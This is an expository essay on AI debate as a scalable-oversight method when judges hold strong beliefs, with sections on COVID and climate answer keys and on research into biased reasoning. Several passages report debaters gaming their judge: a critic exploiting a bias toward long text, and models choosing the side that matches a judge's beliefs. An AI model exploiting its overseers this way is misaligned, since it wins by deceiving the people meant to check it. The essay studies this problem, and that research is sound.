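# Debate on contested claims where judges hold strong prior beliefs

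## Debate, the single adviser and the judge who already has an opinion

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Most tests since then have used judges with no opinion on the question. People have opinions, often firm ones, on COVID-19, vaccines and climate change, and it is much less clear how two skilled advocates affect a judge who already has an answer in mind.

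Debate belongs to the wider field of scalable oversight, which develops methods for people or weaker models to check the work of AI systems that know more than they do. These methods are needed because developers commonly train such systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or rank a model's answers and training pushes the model toward whatever earned high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that when they cannot, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is.

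Debate helps the rater by giving each system an opponent. Each is rewarded for convincing the judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method depends on refuting a lie being easier than telling one convincingly. If it is, training a system to win should also train it to be honest. Irving and colleagues supported this hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge with limited computing time who only checks a proposed answer can settle questions in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle anything in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably far larger. They also ran a small test on images of handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. The classifier saw only a few pixels of each image, chosen by the competing agents. Its accuracy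 rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

The digit test used a classifier as the judge, so it did not test how a stake in the answer affects judgment, and the pixels were easy to check. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) listed two questions the test left open: whether the assumption about lying holds beyond statements that are easy to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

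### One claim under two procedures

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) collected claims for an experiment with human judges, and their procedure shows how debate works in practice. One of the claims was "Homemade cloth masks are less effective than proper surgical ones", where effectiveness means how well the masks block airborne bacteria and viruses.

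The judge first marks the claim true or false and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of the language model GPT-4o then argue, one for "true" and one for "false". Each can cite web pages from a pool gathered in advance by the researchers, who deliberately mixed reliable sources with misinformation. The judge has no access to the sources and sees only what the debaters write. The debater for "true" might open with laboratory measurements of how many particles pass through cloth and surgical masks. Its opponent might reply that cloth masks vary, and that a snug one with several layers could do better than a loose surgical one. The judge then writes a response, perhaps asking whether the measurements used particles of the size that carries the virus. After three such rounds, the judge again marks the claim true or false, gives a new confidence and explains the decision in writing.

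Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single AI adviser that researchers assign to argue for the wrong answer half the time. If the adviser has to argue that the mask claim is false, the judge hears about fit and layers but has to think of the particle measurements unaided. The judge can ask questions, but every reply comes from an adviser instructed that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

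Michael and colleagues introduced an adviser who is wrong half the time as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, in which a model has learned to argue well for whatever it happens to say. The even split also makes the comparison with debate fair, because exactly one of the two sides in a debate is right. But Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that this is probably a weak baseline, because an adviser who is right only half the time is easy to beat. They therefore also tested open consultancy, an idea they credit to Roger (2024), in which a single adviser argues for the answer it would choose itself.

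Open consultancy is closer to how people use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the judge in a consultancy. Both hear from only one adviser, but an everyday assistant isn't randomly assigned a side to argue. On the mask claim, an open adviser would defend whichever answer it thought correct, so the judge would be at risk mainly when the adviser was mistaken.

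The claim about cloth and surgical masks also shows that a judge's general belief about a subject does not determine their verdict on a specific claim. Someone who trusts masks might reject the claim because it sounds like an attack on masks, or accept it because doctors wear surgical masks. Someone who thinks masks are useless might accept it as an admission that masks have flaws, or reject it because they think neither kind does anything. Rahman and colleagues use this claim to argue that a correct general belief does not guarantee a correct verdict.

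### Why earlier experiments chose judges without opinions

A test of debate needs questions with known answers so that experimenters can tell whether the judge got it right. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) adds that the wrong answer has to be plausible, the debaters have to know more than the judge, and the judge has to be able to check at least some facts but should not know the answer upfront. The essay lists questions that probe a known human bias as optional, and warns that testing ethical bias may make it harder to find a reliable answer key.

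Reading comprehension with a hidden text meets most of these requirements. Michael and colleagues used difficult questions about obscure science-fiction stories and let only the debaters read the story. The debaters were human, mostly undergraduates from New York University's debate team. They wrote turns of up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotation, and the software highlighted real quotations so that the judge could trust them. After each round, the judge assigned a probability to each answer and could stop or accept a small points penalty to hear more. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% of the time after consultancies.

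In 91% of the debates, the judge gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% before any argument. Nearly all of the accuracy above a coin flip must therefore have come from the arguments and quotations.

Hiding the story completely may also have affected the result. Earlier experiments on the same kind of question had found no benefit from debate, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) notes that they ran for only one or two rounds and let judges read the story for a short time. Judges in the later experiment could also question the debaters, so the different result has several possible causes. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) kept the story hidden and replaced the human debaters with language models. Kenton and colleagues then moved on to mathematics, coding, logic and science questions,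 and used language models as judges too. Judges seldom have strong beliefs about a logic puzzle, even when they lack the skill to solve it.

It was sensible to start with judges who had no opinion on the question, but this left out judges who already had one and might find it hard to give up. Someone who starts at 50% on the plot of an unfamiliar story can easily accept the better argument, but a person who has refused a vaccine, or urged their parents to get one, may have to admit a mistake to do so.

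### What changes when the judge has a view

Prior beliefs make debate results harder to interpret. If 70 of 100 judges already hold the right answer and the debate changes nobody's mind, accuracy afterwards is 70%. It would also be 70% if 50 had started out right and the arguments had won over 20 more. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that researchers must measure beliefs before the debate. The older remedy, which Kenton and colleagues used, is to have the judge model answer the same questions without a debate and compare the averages. Asking each judge before and after is more informative because it also shows how many judges the arguments moved from wrong to right and how many they moved the other way, even when the average stays the same.

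The other difficulty is that training rewards an AI debater for winning, and with an opinionated judge one way to win may be to tell the judge what the judge already believes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that debaters do exploit a judge's weak spots. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems in two roles, one proposing a solution and the other attacking it, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs the critic wrote longer and longer messages until it won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward lengthy text. A word limit on the critic fixed this. Accuracy then peaked at about 75% and held up, whereas with a single player trained against the same judge it peaked at 73% and fell as the player learned to fool the judge. The researchers still think that debate training probably leads players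 to exploit the judge by default, unless someone restricts them.

A judge's convictions about vaccines are harder to detect and limit than a preference for long answers, and some evidence suggests that current models take account of such convictions without being trained to. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first recorded where four language models stood on 145 moral and other subjective questions. They then described to each model a judge who would probably take the opposite view, and let the model choose which side to argue. In one case, the model put doing one's duty above retribution, and the judge was described as a vindictive person who liked vigilante justice. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge, even though they were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed.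 The judge that decided these debates was another language model instructed to stay objective, so the experiment does not show that siding with a judge's beliefs works.

 

In 2019, before language models could hold a debate worth judging, Irving and Askell asked whether people are good enough judges for debate to work. Their intuition was that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it, though the threshold might differ widely from one question to the next. They thought a biased judge who is willing to adjust once someone points out the bias could end up giving unbiased verdicts, but one with strong confirmation bias might accept misleading evidence and refuse to hear what is wrong with it. A debater's best strategy against that second judge could be quite malicious. Irving and Askell proposed running debates with people in all the roles, and finding out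 whether good judges can be identified, trained or combined into teams.

### Three kinds of contested claim

A contested claim is a factual claim on which sizeable groups of people hold firm, opposing views. Who disagrees, and about what, varies between claims and affects what a debate could achieve.

Climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, but part of the public does not. Researchers can treat the scientific consensus as the correct answer and count how many judges move toward it. One worry peculiar to this case is that a debate gives both sides equal space whatever the state of the evidence, so a judge who doesn't know about the consensus could conclude that the experts are split.

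Experts disagree about the origin of COVID-19, chiefly over whether the virus passed to people from animals or escaped from a laboratory. There is no agreed answer to score judges against, and a judge who ends the debate at 60% may have reasoned better than one who ends it at 95%. Rahman and colleagues nevertheless used the question to sort judges, treating the belief that the virus was man-made as a sign of a skeptical judge, along with the belief that vaccines or masks are ineffective. "Man-made" is a narrower idea than a laboratory escape, since a natural virus can also escape from a laboratory, and someone who suspects that this happened has no clear yes or no answer to give.

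Other disputes look factual but depend partly on values. One example, from the same survey, is whether COVID-19 vaccines are safe and effective. Two people can accept the same figures for side effects and still disagree about "safe" because they differ on how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. More evidence will not resolve that difference. The moral questions that Carro and colleagues used depend most on values, so the researchers could measure who persuaded the judge but not whether the judge was right. Irving and Askell expected some disagreements of this sort to remain even if people had unlimited knowledge and time to think. They suggested that an AI system should recognize such disagreements, then either choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right or leave the matter to further human deliberation.

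A single subject can raise both moral questions and factual ones, some of which are harder to settle than others. A laboratory can measure how many particles get through a cloth mask. It is harder to establish how much mask-wearing slowed the pandemic, and whether schools should have required masks depends on what one thinks children were owed.

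## What counts as the right answer on a disputed claim

To say that a judge got the mask claim right, researchers need an answer key, a set of labels they treat as correct. When the question is about a hidden science-fiction story, anyone who has read the story can supply the key. For claims about COVID-19 or the climate, someone has to build the key from journal articles, an encyclopedia or fact-checkers' verdicts, and any mistakes in those sources affect the judges' scores.

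### Labels from journal articles

Rahman and colleagues took their COVID-19 claims and labels from a dataset of 1,504 claims that Wang, Harwood and colleagues (2023) built and described in *Check-COVID*. A program searched well-regarded news sites, including The New York Times, The Washington Post and the BBC, for passages that cite a journal article. An annotator then read the news paragraph beside the abstract of the cited article, picked out or wrote a claim, and marked the sentences in the abstract that supported it. The annotator produced false claims by rewriting true ones to mean the opposite. For example, "Cloth masks offer much less protection against infection than medical masks" became "Cloth masks are just as effective at preventing infection as medical masks".

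The annotators were eight graduate students, four from the life sciences and four from natural language processing. Wang and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed, because each wrote different claims. Instead, reviewers checked every annotation, and the researchers proofread the final set. These checks should catch misread abstracts but not errors in the abstracts themselves. "Supported" means that a claim matches one article, so a small early study produces as firm a label as a large trial.

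The dataset has a third label, "not enough information", on 495 of the claims. Wang and colleagues created these cases by pairing a claim with a sentence that the annotator had not chosen as evidence, so a claim with this label may be well established rather than an open scientific question.

Reversing true claims can also make the false versions recognizable by their wording. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to avoid "not" and "no" when they reversed a claim. Among the claims that annotators wrote themselves, 32% of the refuted ones still contain one of these words, compared with 10% of the supported ones. A judge who knew nothing about COVID-19 could use this difference to do better than chance.

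### What "disputed" means in Climate-FEVER

*CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2020) started with more than 3,000 claims that people had made online, half from scientifically informed sources and half from climate skeptics. Climate scientists judged 1,535 of them clear enough to check. For each of these, software picked out the five most relevant sentences it could find in Wikipedia, and at least two annotators marked each sentence as supporting the claim, refuting it or doing neither.

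The label for the whole claim follows from those five sentences. A claim is "supported" if at least one sentence supports it and none refutes it, "refuted" if at least one refutes it and none supports it, and "disputed" if there is evidence on both sides. The final count was 655 supported claims, 253 refuted, 153 disputed and 474 without enough information.

So "disputed" describes what software found in Wikipedia, and is weak evidence of whether scientists or the public disagree. Many people reject the claim that humans are warming the planet, but it would count as supported if each of the five sentences either supported it or was neutral. One claim labeled disputed was that carbon dioxide rises had lagged temperature rises by 200 to 1,000 years.

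The annotators often disagreed about what a sentence showed. Diggelmann and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce. Alpha averaged 0.334 and ranged from 0.091 to 0.522 across ten batches of claims. The share of sentences that every annotator labeled the same way ranged from 20% to 75%. Some of the disagreement was over how closely a sentence had to match the claim. One claim was that the oceans would rise by six meters if the Greenland ice sheet melted, and the climate scientists accepted a sentence with a slightly different number as support.

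Diggelmann and colleagues suggest that experts agree with each other more than other annotators do, but their figures don't support this. The two batches they cite had agreement scores of only 0.283 and 0.106. A batch labeled by two people who had done the task before reached 0.431, which hints that practice helps. Diggelmann and colleagues also write that nobody can assign a final verdict to disputed claims, and that they labeled whole claims only to measure how well software performs.

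A judge who must answer true or false can't be scored on a disputed claim. For a second experiment, in which all the judges were language models, Rahman and colleagues chose 184 claims from this dataset and counted 146 as true and 37 as false (one is unaccounted for). A judge who always answered "true" would have scored about 80%. Their COVID-19 experiment avoided this by balancing true and false claims across judges.

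Labels borrowed from fact-checkers can be lopsided in the other direction. *Automatic Claim Review for Climate Science via Explanation Generation* (2021) describes a set of claims from Climate Feedback, a website where scientists review statements in the news. Reviewers use the site almost entirely to refute errors, so nearly every claim is incorrect or partly incorrect, and a judge who distrusted every claim would score very well. Datasets still commonly borrow such labels. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) lists one with 1,353 news claims about COVID-19 and verdicts from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes.

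### From 1,504 claims to 121

Rahman and colleagues kept only about 8% of the COVID-19 claims. They gave GPT-4o six criteria, asked it which claims met all of them, and then went through the results by hand. The criteria were:

- The wrong answer is plausible to someone who isn't an expert.
- People's existing beliefs could affect their first answer.
- The claim contains specific facts that reliable sources can confirm or refute.
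- Neither style nor wording gives the answer away.
- The claim resembles ones that fact-checkers really face.
- The claim is neither vague nor out of date.

These rules are sensible for a test that needs definite answers, but they exclude much of what people argue about. "Vaccines are safe" is too vague to pass, and the origin of COVID-19 fails because no source can settle it. The last criterion also excludes facts that were true in 2019 or 2020 but may not be true now, and such changes may be one reason some people stopped trusting health officials.

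The remaining claims are on contested subjects, but the claims themselves may not be contested. Published examples include "Men often have higher levels of antibodies than women once exposed to COVID-19" and a claim that the ability to fly led bats to evolve protection against viruses. Few people hold firm views on either. GPT-4o estimated whether a person's beliefs would affect the answer, and the criterion was only that they might. A judge who distrusts vaccines could therefore have an open mind about the bat claim, and changing their answer on it is much easier than changing their mind about vaccines.

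The wording of some examples also helps the judge. One is the claim that hydroxychloroquine is "consistently effective" in improving the outlook for hospital patients, which is easy to refute because of the word "consistently". Another is the claim that the drug molnupiravir gave promising results in early studies on cells and animals. Its label is safe only because the claim is modest enough to stay true however the drug later performed in people.

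### Agreement among fact-checkers

Political scientists were questioning fact-checkers' verdicts well before anyone used answer keys to score AI debates. Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking* that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as if it were one, and that they rate predictions as accurate or inaccurate before the events have happened. They thought both habits assumed that facts are unambiguous, which leaves no room for genuine political debate about them.

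Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that they had drawn part of their evidence from organizations that don't check facts regularly or consistently, and so had repeated the selection problem they complained of. The paper also reports a study that found fact-checking to be highly consistent, and defends the practice for as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception.

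Uscinski (2015) replied in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* that agreement among fact-checkers doesn't establish accuracy. They might agree because they all have access to the truth, or because they share the same political biases. He added that Amazeen had overlooked the difference between facts that anyone can verify and contestable claims about cause and effect.

Uscinski is right that agreement between two fact-checkers can't show that both are right, though disagreement does show that at least one is wrong. How much this matters depends on the claim. If several checkers look up the same published figure and report the same number, shared bias is an unlikely explanation. It is more plausible when they judge how far masks slowed the pandemic, because they have to decide which studies to trust.

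The claim filter handles some of these objections but not others. It excludes predictions because no source can confirm them yet. The claim about bats passed, although it combines an undisputed fact (no other mammals fly) with a theory about how bats evolved. A judge who accepts the fact but doubts the theory has to give one answer to both.

### How wrong labels change the result

Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time and 10% of the labels are wrong, scattered at random. The judge gets credit in two cases: when the answer is right and the label is right (0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5%), and when the answer is wrong and the label is wrong in the same way (0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5%). Measured accuracy is 70%. In general, for true accuracy *a* and a share *e* of wrong labels,

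measured accuracy = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + *a*(1 − 2*e*).

If a fraction *e* of the labels is wrong, the measured difference between two procedures is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2*e*. If debate's true advantage over consultancy is 10 points, the measured gap will be 8 points with 10% of labels wrong and 5 points with 25% wrong. Smaller gaps are harder to tell from chance, and detecting 8 points takes roughly one and a half times as many judgments as detecting 10.

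Random errors in the labels also distort the count of reversals. Suppose a debate moves 20% of judges from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, the measured figures are 18.5% and 6.5%. Harmful reversals then look 30% more common than they are, because some judges who moved to the right answer are counted as having moved away from it.

Random errors in the answer key make a better procedure's lead look smaller but, on average, don't make it look worse than its rival. Errors that all favor one side are more dangerous. Suppose skeptical and mainstream judges are each right on 75 of 100 claims, and the key is wrong on 10 of the 100, each time giving the consensus answer when the skeptical answer is true. Skeptical judges get 8 of those 10 right and mainstream judges get 3, but the key marks all of these correct answers wrong.

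| | Right on the 90 well-labeled claims | Right on the 10 mislabeled claims | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptical judges | 67 | 8 | 75% | 69% |
| Mainstream judges | 72 | 3 | 75% | 79% |

The key marks 8 of the skeptical judges' right answers as wrong and 7 of the mainstream judges' wrong answers as right, which creates a 10-point gap between two equally good groups. The key can also be misleading about procedures. If skeptical judges abandoned 4 of those 8 right answers because of a debate, their measured accuracy would rise by 4 points.

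A lean of this kind is plausible because of how Wang and colleagues built their dataset. The true claims are statements that major news outlets backed with a journal article, and the false claims are their opposites. Apart from annotator error, a label is wrong only if the outlet and the article were mistaken, and the error then favors what they reported. It is unknown how many of the 121 claims have such labels. The lean would affect the two groups of judges differently only on claims where their beliefs lead them to different answers, which is doubtful for the claim about bats. But a dozen wrong labels would be about a tenth of the set, and since many judges saw each claim, recruiting more judges would not average out the errors.

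### A debate with no answer key

There is no answer key for the origin of COVID-19, but two people each staked $100,000 on a debate about it, which Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes at length. One of them was Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur whose project Rootclaim tries to answer disputed questions by putting numbers on each piece of evidence. To estimate the odds that Vladimir Putin had cancer, for example, Rootclaim started with how common cancer is among Russian men in their sixties. It then multiplied the odds by six because his face had become swollen, which it thought was six times as common in cancer patients, and halved them because he had kept his hair.

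Wilf had offered to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions, including that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student with no debating experience, took the bet, though the sum was a large part of what he owned.

The two sides agreed on two judges. Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur, had a background in bacteriology and immunology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician, had worked on mathematical virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. In each of three sessions, both sides argued for an hour and a half and then spent three hours answering questions from the judges and each other.

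Much of the first session was about early cases in Wuhan. Miller pointed out that the first confirmed patient was a vendor at a wet market that sold wildlife, and that half of the first 40 cases had links to the market. Wilf replied that the other half had none, and that a Mr. Chen, who had no connection to the market, had fallen ill on December 8, before the vendor. Miller answered that Chen had gone to hospital on December 8 with a dental problem and caught the virus there on December 16. Wilf objected that this rested on an anonymous interview, and that whoever infected Chen must have been ill even earlier.

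In the second session, the biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin took Wilf's place. He based his argument on two early strains of the virus, lineages A and B. Lineage A is closer to related bat viruses, yet every known case at the market was lineage B, so he concluded that the virus had been spreading elsewhere first. Miller answered that lineage B was twice as common and more genetically varied, which suggests that it reached people first. In his account, the virus split into two strains in animals, and infected animals then brought both strains to the market.

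Both judges decided for Miller and a natural origin. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) blamed the way they had combined the two sides' numbers. In this account, Rootclaim avoided extreme odds to be fair to the opposing theory, while Miller did not. Judges who couldn't tell who was right settled on something like an average, which favored the side with the more extreme figures. For example, if Rootclaim put the odds on one piece of evidence at 10 to 1 for a laboratory origin and Miller put them at 1,000 to 1 for a natural one, the geometric mean would be 10 to 1 for a natural origin.

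If judges average like this, debaters have a reason to exaggerate, and an AI system trained to win would probably discover that. It is less clear that exaggeration decided the bet. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, a follow-up to the review, the blogger accepts that Miller gave his most extreme odds as a joke and reports that many people held them against him, so exaggeration can evidently also make a debater less credible.

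Before the debate, Miller thought a smart, unbiased judge would choose a natural origin 80% of the time, so the chance of both judges choosing the laboratory was 20% of 20%, or 4%. That holds only if the judges' errors are independent. Two people who hear the same 15 hours of argument could both be misled by one strong presentation or one uncorrected mistake, and then the risk would be closer to 20%. For the same reason, a unanimous verdict is weaker evidence than it looks. Uscinski made a similar argument about fact-checkers who agree. The debate also included no way to measure whether the judges were accurate.

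### Official answers since 2025

Governments and international bodies have not supplied an answer key either. For years the CIA said it could not tell whether the COVID-19 pandemic began in a laboratory or in nature. KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab* reports that the agency's director, William Burns, asked his analysts near the end of the Biden administration to make a clear determination. In January 2025 the CIA announced that it judged a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence, and that both origins remained plausible. According to CBS News, the finding was not based on new intelligence.

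Anyone using the CIA's position as the answer key would have had no answer in 2024 for the claim that a research-related origin of COVID-19 is more likely. In 2025 the answer would have been "true", although the evidence was the same.

The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) went much further and presented a laboratory leak as the pandemic's true origin. That June, a panel of independent experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) reported that the weight of the evidence suggested the virus had spread from animals. But China had not shared early genetic sequences or information about safety at the Wuhan laboratories, and WHO (2025) quoted its director-general as saying that "all hypotheses must remain on the table". The panel was also divided, and Terra Daily reported that one member resigned that week and three others asked to have their names removed from the report.

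In 2026, 23 of the panel's 27 original members restated their view in *COVID's origins*, a comment in *Nature*. They wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, but that without more data no one can be certain when, where or how the virus reached people. That June the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence released documents under the headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which treats the leak as a fact. US Right to Know judged in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* that the press release went further than the documents appear to. IBTimes UK wrote in *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci* (2026) that the science was far less settled than the press release's headline implied.

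A judge who finished a debate thinking that a natural origin was more likely would be right by the WHO panel's assessment and wrong by the CIA's. Choosing the panel because its members are scientists is defensible, but experts may not be a suitable standard for a method meant to go beyond them. Beliefs about the origin have also become a less reliable way to identify skeptical judges, because the US government now endorses a laboratory leak and a person might suspect one because they trust official sources.

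Fact-checkers can avoid ruling on a disputed question by checking whether a claim reports its source accurately. When the Daily Mail announced that the CIA now said COVID-19 "DID" come from a Chinese laboratory, Science Feedback rated the headline "misrepresents source". It didn't need to know where the virus came from, because the CIA had published what it thought and how confident it was. Researchers could write debate claims about what a source concluded and get a reliable answer key. But they would then learn whether judges can work out what the CIA concluded, when the dispute is about where the virus came from.

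## How people weigh evidence against what they already believe

A perfect answer key can show that a judge gave the wrong answer after a good debate, but not whether the judge reasoned badly. The judge may have weighed the arguments fairly but started out too sure of the wrong answer for them to change it, or may have weighed them unfairly because they were unwelcome. Psychologists and political scientists have disagreed for decades about how common this unfair weighing is.

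### A strong belief or a biased one

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two judges hear evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. The first judge initially gives the claim a 10% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. The evidence raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about 31%. The second starts at 40%, or 2 to 3, and ends at 8 to 3, or about 73%. Only the second judge switches from "false" to "true", but both used the evidence correctly, so a judge's failure to switch does not prove bias. Another independent piece of evidence of the same strength would bring the first judge to 64%.

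The number of points a judge moves can be misleading too. The same evidence raises a judge who started at 90% by about 7 points, to 97%, compared with 21 points for the judge who started at 10% and 33 for the one who started at 40%. If skeptical judges move more points after a debate than mainstream judges, it may just be because they had more room to move.

Judges are biased when they adjust the likelihood ratio to suit their belief. Suppose a judge thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true, then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The judge should now put the chance at 31%, but a judge who treats the evidence as only twice as likely will put it at 18%. Both figures lead to the answer "false", so you can't detect the bias from the verdict alone.

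The difference grows as evidence accumulates. *Modeling surgeon belief updating under bias* describes a simulated surgeon who is 90% sure that one kind of shoulder replacement is better than another, then reads ten trials that all favor the other kind. Without bias, the surgeon's confidence falls to about 25%. With a confirmation bias that discounts each trial contradicting the surgeon's belief, it falls only to 64%. A surgeon who starts at 50% ends at about 2% with or without the bias, because after the first trial the remaining trials all support what the surgeon now believes. Earlier debate experiments mostly used judges who started near 50%, so they could have missed such a bias even if their judges had it.

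Gerber and Green use Bayes' rule in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias* (1999) to defend people who find fault with unwelcome studies. In their example, a supervisor reviews an employee's work, talks to a dozen colleagues and concludes that the employee is doing badly. One last colleague then calls the employee very capable. The supervisor can reasonably suspect that this colleague is mistaken, even though the colleague is no less reliable than the others.

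They also give a formula for beliefs about quantities. A person's best guess is *m*, with variance *s*² (the larger the variance, the less sure the person is). A report then arrives with the figure *x* and variance *r*². The new best guess is

*m* + (*x* − *m*) × *s*² / (*s*² + *r*²).

Suppose someone thinks masks cut infections by 5%, then reads a study that puts the figure at 45%. If the study's estimate has three times the variance of the person's own, it gets a quarter of the weight, and the person's new estimate is 5 + 40 × ¼ = 15%. The person may well call the study unconvincing, because its figure still looks 30 points too high, even after moving 10 points toward it.

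On this account, giving an unwelcome study a low rating is weak evidence of bias, and shifting one's belief away from the study's conclusion is much stronger evidence. Gerber and Green allow two exceptions. People who want different things from a policy can draw opposite conclusions about it from the same facts, and people who trust different parts of a mixed body of evidence can move further apart. For example, two judges of the mask claim could move apart if one trusted laboratory measurements and the other trusted only studies of people wearing masks in daily life.

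### The death-penalty experiment

Much of the case that people weigh evidence in a biased way goes back to *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about the death penalty and picked 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favor and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one that found the death penalty deters murder and one that found it doesn't. One study compared neighboring states with and without the penalty, and the other compared murder rates over time. The researchers varied which method went with which result.

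For each study, the students first read a card stating only the result and reported how much it had changed their views. They then read about the method and what critics said about it. After that, they rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, explained their ratings in writing, and again reported any change in their views. All the scales ran from −8 to 8.

The students rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing, which Lord and colleagues called biased assimilation. The same mixed evidence also apparently drove supporters and opponents of the death penalty further apart, since after both studies each group reported holding its original view more strongly.

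Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the experiment with 118 people they recruited online, using updated versions of the original materials. Their appendix gives both sets of results:

| | How convincing: study finding deterrence | How convincing: study finding none | Reported change in support for the death penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.4 | −1.8 | +1.5 |
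| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | 0.1 | −1.7 |
| Supporters, repeat | 4.0 | −0.1 | +2.6 |
| Opponents, repeat | −1.5 | 0.7 | −3.1 |

The result holds up, but there are good reasons to doubt that it shows polarization. Lord and colleagues relied on the students' own reports of how much their opinions had changed, which may be inaccurate, and never compared their opinions before and after. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found biased assimilation and self-reported polarization on capital punishment. But according to Gerber and Green, the polarization disappeared when Miller's team measured opinions directly before and after, and essays that participants wrote afterwards showed very little sign of it.

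Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguish people who move from a moderate position to an extreme one from people who move from neutral to moderate. They count only the first change as genuine polarization, and found that it occurs but is infrequent.

Guess and Coppock object instead that every student in the 1979 study read the same mixed evidence. To learn how evidence changes opinions, researchers have to give different evidence to randomly chosen groups and compare the groups.

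In the 1979 experiment, both groups of students reported moving toward a study's result when they had seen only that result. Supporters, for example, moved 0.7 points against the death penalty after the study that found no deterrence. They reported moving back only once they had read the details and the criticisms. Debates supply criticism of every argument, so a judge looking for a reason to dismiss an unwelcome point will always have one. The repeat of the experiment gives this idea less support, because its participants hardly moved after an unwelcome result even before they saw any criticism.

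### Motivated reasoning

Lord and colleagues showed that people rate evidence unevenly, and the psychologist Ziva Kunda offered an explanation. Taber and Lodge (2006) summarize and extend it in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*. In their version, all reasoning has a motive. Sometimes people want to be accurate, so they look for evidence and consider it carefully. At other times they want to defend a particular conclusion, and they use the same mental abilities to do that. In Taber and Lodge's theory, a feeling for or against something comes to mind before any deliberate thought and steers what follows, however hard the person tries to be fair. They don't think that people knowingly deceive themselves.

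One of Kunda's experiments separates the motive from the prior belief. According to Gerber and Green, she chose coffee drinkers and non-drinkers with roughly the same opinion about the dangers of coffee, and gave them scientific evidence about whether it harms women's health. Women who drank coffee found the evidence of harm less convincing. Since the groups started with similar beliefs, a difference in priors can't easily explain this. Other researchers later ran a version that also matched drinkers and non-drinkers on their beliefs. Evidence of harm made both groups more worried, though the drinkers' worry increased less.

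Taber and Lodge looked for stronger effects in two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 262 students. They suspected that earlier studies had missed polarization because those studies used dull arguments and measured opinions with a single question. So they took their arguments from real campaign groups and political parties, and measured opinions with six questions before and after students saw the arguments.

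In one task, students could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labeled with its source. Those who knew most about politics chose sources on their own side 70 to 75% of the time. In another task, students rated four arguments for a policy and four against it. The researchers repeatedly told them to set their feelings aside, but students with strong views or good political knowledge still rated arguments on their own side as stronger. They also spent about 25 to 50% longer on opposing arguments. The thoughts that students listed in the second experiment showed that they spent this time mostly thinking of objections. They tended to accept arguments they agreed with after little thought.

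Some students' opinions also became more extreme. Among the most politically knowledgeable third of those who rated arguments on affirmative action, opinions ended up about 27% further from the middle. Students with weak opinions did not polarize. Taber and Lodge measured opinions directly, so the main complaint about the 1979 experiment doesn't apply. But they had no comparison group that answered the questions twice without reading arguments in between, so some of the change may have come from just thinking about the subject.

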